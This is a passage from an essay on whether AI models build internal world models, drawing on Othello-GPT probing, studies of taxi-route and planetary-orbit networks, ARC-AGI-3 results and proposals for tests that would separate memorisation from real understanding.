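Researchers can also look for a world model inside the network, where they can find one even if the network plays poorly. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from random legal games of Othello. Players of this game place discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip their opponent's discs. The training data didn't include the board or the rules, but after training only about one in 10,000 of the network's predicted moves was illegal.

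The researchers then trained a *probe*, a second network that predicts what is on each square from the first network's *activations* (the numbers it computes while processing the moves). The probe was wrong about fewer than 2% of squares, compared with about a quarter when it used the activations of an untrained network.

A probe might find information that the network never uses, so the researchers also changed the network's activations until the probe decoded a different board, for example one with a disc switched to the other colour. The network's predictions then mostly fitted the altered board, even when no real game could have produced it. The encoded board therefore affected which moves the network predicted as legal.

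Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) later found that a much simpler probe could read the board if it labelled discs "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white. The network represented the board relative to the player whose turn it was, somewhat as an egocentric description gives locations relative to the observer. Researchers had more trouble finding the board at first because they were looking for black and white discs, as a person would describe them.

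An article in The Gradient argues that Othello is a special case because people can play it entirely with pen and paper. They can't sweep a floor that way, so a model of symbols may not carry over to the physical world. This is a good reason not to infer much about robots from Othello, but it matters less for text adventures and grid games, which also consist entirely of symbols.

### Good directions from a bad map

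In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a network could navigate well with an incoherent map. They trained networks on turn-by-turn directions between taxi pickup and drop-off points in New York. Nearly every turn the networks produced was legal, and they usually reached the destination. A probe could also identify the current junction about nine times out of ten.

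The researchers tested the map using the principle from formal language theory that two histories lead to the same state if exactly the same continuations are possible after each. In the three-room house, a player can reach the study directly from the hall or through the kitchen. If nobody has touched the lever, both routes leave the game in the same state, so the map should allow the same next moves after either. It should also distinguish the kitchen from the study, because the player can go north-west only from the study.

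The network trained on shortest routes mostly failed this test. It treated two routes to the same junction as equivalent in only about one case in ten. To draw the street map its directions implied, the researchers had to include streets that do not exist, some of which passed over other streets. When they forced it to make a wrong turn about 1% of the time, the share of valid journeys fell from nearly all to about two thirds.

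A player's map can be wrong in places that its usual routes never use. Suppose a player believes that the north-west passage from the study leads to the hall, when it actually leads to the kitchen. Starting from the hall, the player can still win in the usual four actions, because that plan never takes the passage from the study. But if it starts in the study and a bookcase blocks the way west, it takes the passage to the kitchen, believes it is in the hall, and tries to go north to reach the kitchen.

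Training data also matters. The taxi network trained on random routes had a more coherent map and handled detours much better than the one trained on shortest routes. An efficient route shows only a small part of a city, and a game's walkthrough likewise omits most wrong turns. This may help explain why models that remembered *Zork*'s solution had trouble once they departed from it, though the taxi study did not test games like *Zork*.

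In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked what a network carries over to a new task. They trained a network on simulated planetary orbits, which it learned to predict very accurately, and then gave it a little data about the forces between the bodies. If it had learned Newtonian mechanics, that data should have been almost enough for it to predict the forces. But its predictions implied a strange law that changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

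MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* explains the result by comparing Kepler with Newton. Both could predict the orbits of planets, but Newton's laws also apply to things Kepler's rules do not cover, such as a falling stone. A tester therefore cannot tell from a good prediction which kind of model produced it. Sendhil Mullainathan, the study's senior author, says that even defining understanding was a challenge.

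The same study offers a way to reconcile these results with those from Othello-GPT. When the researchers retrained Othello networks on new tasks, the networks tended to treat boards with the same legal next moves as alike. Predicting legal moves doesn't require telling such boards apart. A network may encode the whole board, as the probes showed, but rely mainly on the legal moves when it learns a new task.

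Each of these networks learned one kind of sequence from scratch, so the results are weak evidence about models trained on much of the internet. But Vafa, Chang and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a similar force problem in a prompt, and the models did not recover Newton's law either. Qin and colleagues found that open language models store relationships mainly as separate pairs and join them when asked, which suggests that a model can have a usable map without storing it in one piece. None of these studies examined Astra's internals.

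### A model that writes the rules as a program

Astra's written notes are easier to inspect. In the ARC-AGI-3 game s5i5, it used a compact shorthand to record the current level, the direction of a hub and the lengths of several mechanisms, and matched operations to the exact controls. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), who had campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, calls it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds them. Marcus thinks the key open question is how robust this ability is, and complains that outsiders know little about how the system works.

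Harnesses such as Schema make a model's rules explicit enough to run. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares finding these rules to physics and divides it into two problems. The model first has to decide which parts of the grid are objects and which of their properties matter. It then has to find how each action changes them. Someone who understands the game can do both, and the harness leaves both to the model.

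A program that fits the past may still be wrong. After two pulls of the lever, everything the player has seen fits both the rule "each pull switches the door" and the rule "the first pull opens the door, the second shuts it, and later pulls do nothing". The player can distinguish them only by pulling a third time. A model that notices this ambiguity and pulls again is acting as a good experimenter would. If it keeps the wrong rule instead, it has summarised its history without understanding the lever.

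Another objection is that the understanding belongs to the harness. This is partly right when the harness supplies a search program that finds the plan. It is less convincing for the rules, because the model wrote and corrected them, much as a student works on paper. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that Chollet expects progress to come from systems that develop solutions to new problems as human programmers do, so it would be hard for him to dismiss programs that a model writes and corrects.

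Gupta and Pruthi (2025) argue in *Beyond World Models* that even a correct program would not be enough for human-like understanding. In one of their cases, a computer made of dominoes, someone could predict exactly which domino will fall next without realising that the dominoes are doing a calculation. According to Papernotes' *Beyond World Models*, their other cases are a mathematical proof and Bohr's theory of the atom, where following each step is different from seeing what problem the work solves.

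This is a fair objection to calling every accurate simulator intelligent, but it sets a higher standard than most games do. A player in ARC-AGI-3 has to work out the rules and the goal, then choose actions that reach the goal. If a model does this in a new game, predicts the results of actions it has not tried, and corrects its rules when those predictions fail, then it has the kind of understanding that models lack according to the no-model argument. It may still not understand why people would design or enjoy such a game.

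### Whether success counts as much as failure

A result is weaker evidence the more often it would occur for some other reason. Let *f* be the chance that a player with a good world model fails anyway, and *s* the chance that a player without one succeeds anyway. A failure multiplies the odds that the player has no world model by (1 − *s*) / *f*. A success multiplies the odds that it has one by (1 − *f*) / *s*. The table uses invented numbers to show how much the test matters.

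| Test | *f* | *s* | Effect of a failure | Effect of a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New game, harness that discards reasoning | 0.9 | 0.01 | 1.1 | 10 |
| Famous game, good harness | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| New game, good harness | 0.1 | 0.01 | 9.9 | 90 |

Failure with a poor harness is almost no evidence that a player lacks understanding, because even a player who understood the game would probably fail. Success with the same harness is strong evidence of understanding. In a famous game, success is the weaker evidence, because a player may succeed from memory. Cognitive Resonance had guessed that agents would improve at *Zork* and asked whether they would do so with a world model. Claude Opus 5.5's perfect score does not show whether it used one.

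Astra's success on the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games is strong evidence because luck and memorised solutions are unlikely explanations, but practice on similar games is harder to rule out. One reader of Alberto's post argues that the benchmark can refute a claim of human-level intelligence but not confirm it, since developers can always build large collections of similar games and train on them. Chollet has taken a milder version of this view about the original ARC puzzles, saying that failing them showed a near-total inability to adapt and passing them showed only some ability to adapt.

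Even if Astra had trained on thousands of puzzle games, its success would still be meaningful, because it would have to find the rules of each new game, as an experienced human player does. But ARC Prize counts only the actions a player takes in the game, not its training. Chollet's definition of intelligence takes prior experience into account, so on that definition the practice would make the comparison of actions less favourable to Astra.

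Astra's success also does not prove that earlier models understood the games they lost. Astra is a different model, and GPT-5.6 Sol still performed well below it with similar memory settings. To learn why an old model failed, testers must rerun that model with the condition they suspect was missing. Crediting the harness for a success requires the same kind of test.

### What a decisive test would need

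Each requirement for a better test comes from an explanation that the existing ones leave open.

Games with new rules guard against a model succeeding from memory. Designers should write the games after the model's training ends and give them mechanics that no public game shares. A new map with familiar rules is not enough, because a model may still recall what the game requires next, as Fable 5 did in *Pokémon FireRed*. Developers should also disclose how many similar games the model practised on.

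Testing people and models under matched conditions shows whether a failure came from the test. Both should have equal chances to take notes, remember earlier levels and recover from mistakes. The most informative design would have both groups play a convenient version, with a readable display and full memory, and an awkward version, with grids of numbers and no record of earlier thoughts. If people also failed in the awkward version, a model's failure there would be weak evidence about its understanding. If the model still failed in the convenient version while people succeeded, the no-model argument would be much stronger. *AI World Models (Keyon Vafa)*, a set of notes on Vafa's work, adds that exams designed for people rely on the assumption that whoever takes them learns as people do. A tester therefore cannot assume that a model that handles one hard question will handle an easier one.

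*Changed layouts* show whether a player knows a game's map or only a route through it. After the player has learned the game, the tester should move the starting point or block a passage, then count how many actions the player needs to adapt. The taxi network would have passed if it had not been tested with detours.

*Questions about interventions* reveal when a player relies on a false causal rule that happens to produce wins. The tester asks the player what an untried action would do, then checks the answer by running the game. The table shows how these last two requirements apply to three players who can all win the ordinary three-room house in four actions.

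| Change or question | Memorised the moves | Has a map, believes "the lever opens the door" | Has a map and the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The passage from kitchen to study is blocked | Gets stuck in the kitchen | Goes back through the hall and wins | Goes back through the hall and wins |
| The door starts open, and the player knows it | Pulls the lever and shuts the door | Goes straight out | Goes straight out |
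| The door starts shut. Where is it after three pulls? | Cannot say | Open | Open |
| The door starts shut. Where is it after two pulls? | Cannot say | Open | Shut |

Only the last question separates the player with the false rule from the one with the right rule. The false rule also gives the correct answer to the question about three pulls, even though that question looks harder. Testers therefore have to choose questions by working out what each plausible false rule would predict, just as a player of the blicket game should choose tests that separate the remaining hypotheses.

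Existing tests each meet some of these requirements. The hidden ARC-AGI-3 games have new rules and add mechanics from level to level, but players never have to predict what will happen. Warrier and colleagues' AutumnBench changes each world after the player has explored it and tests whether the player can predict what will happen, but people saw the worlds as pictures and models read them as text. Testing Astra and its rivals on new AutumnBench worlds, with a second condition in which people read the same text, would come much closer to producing a result that one of the two arguments could not explain.
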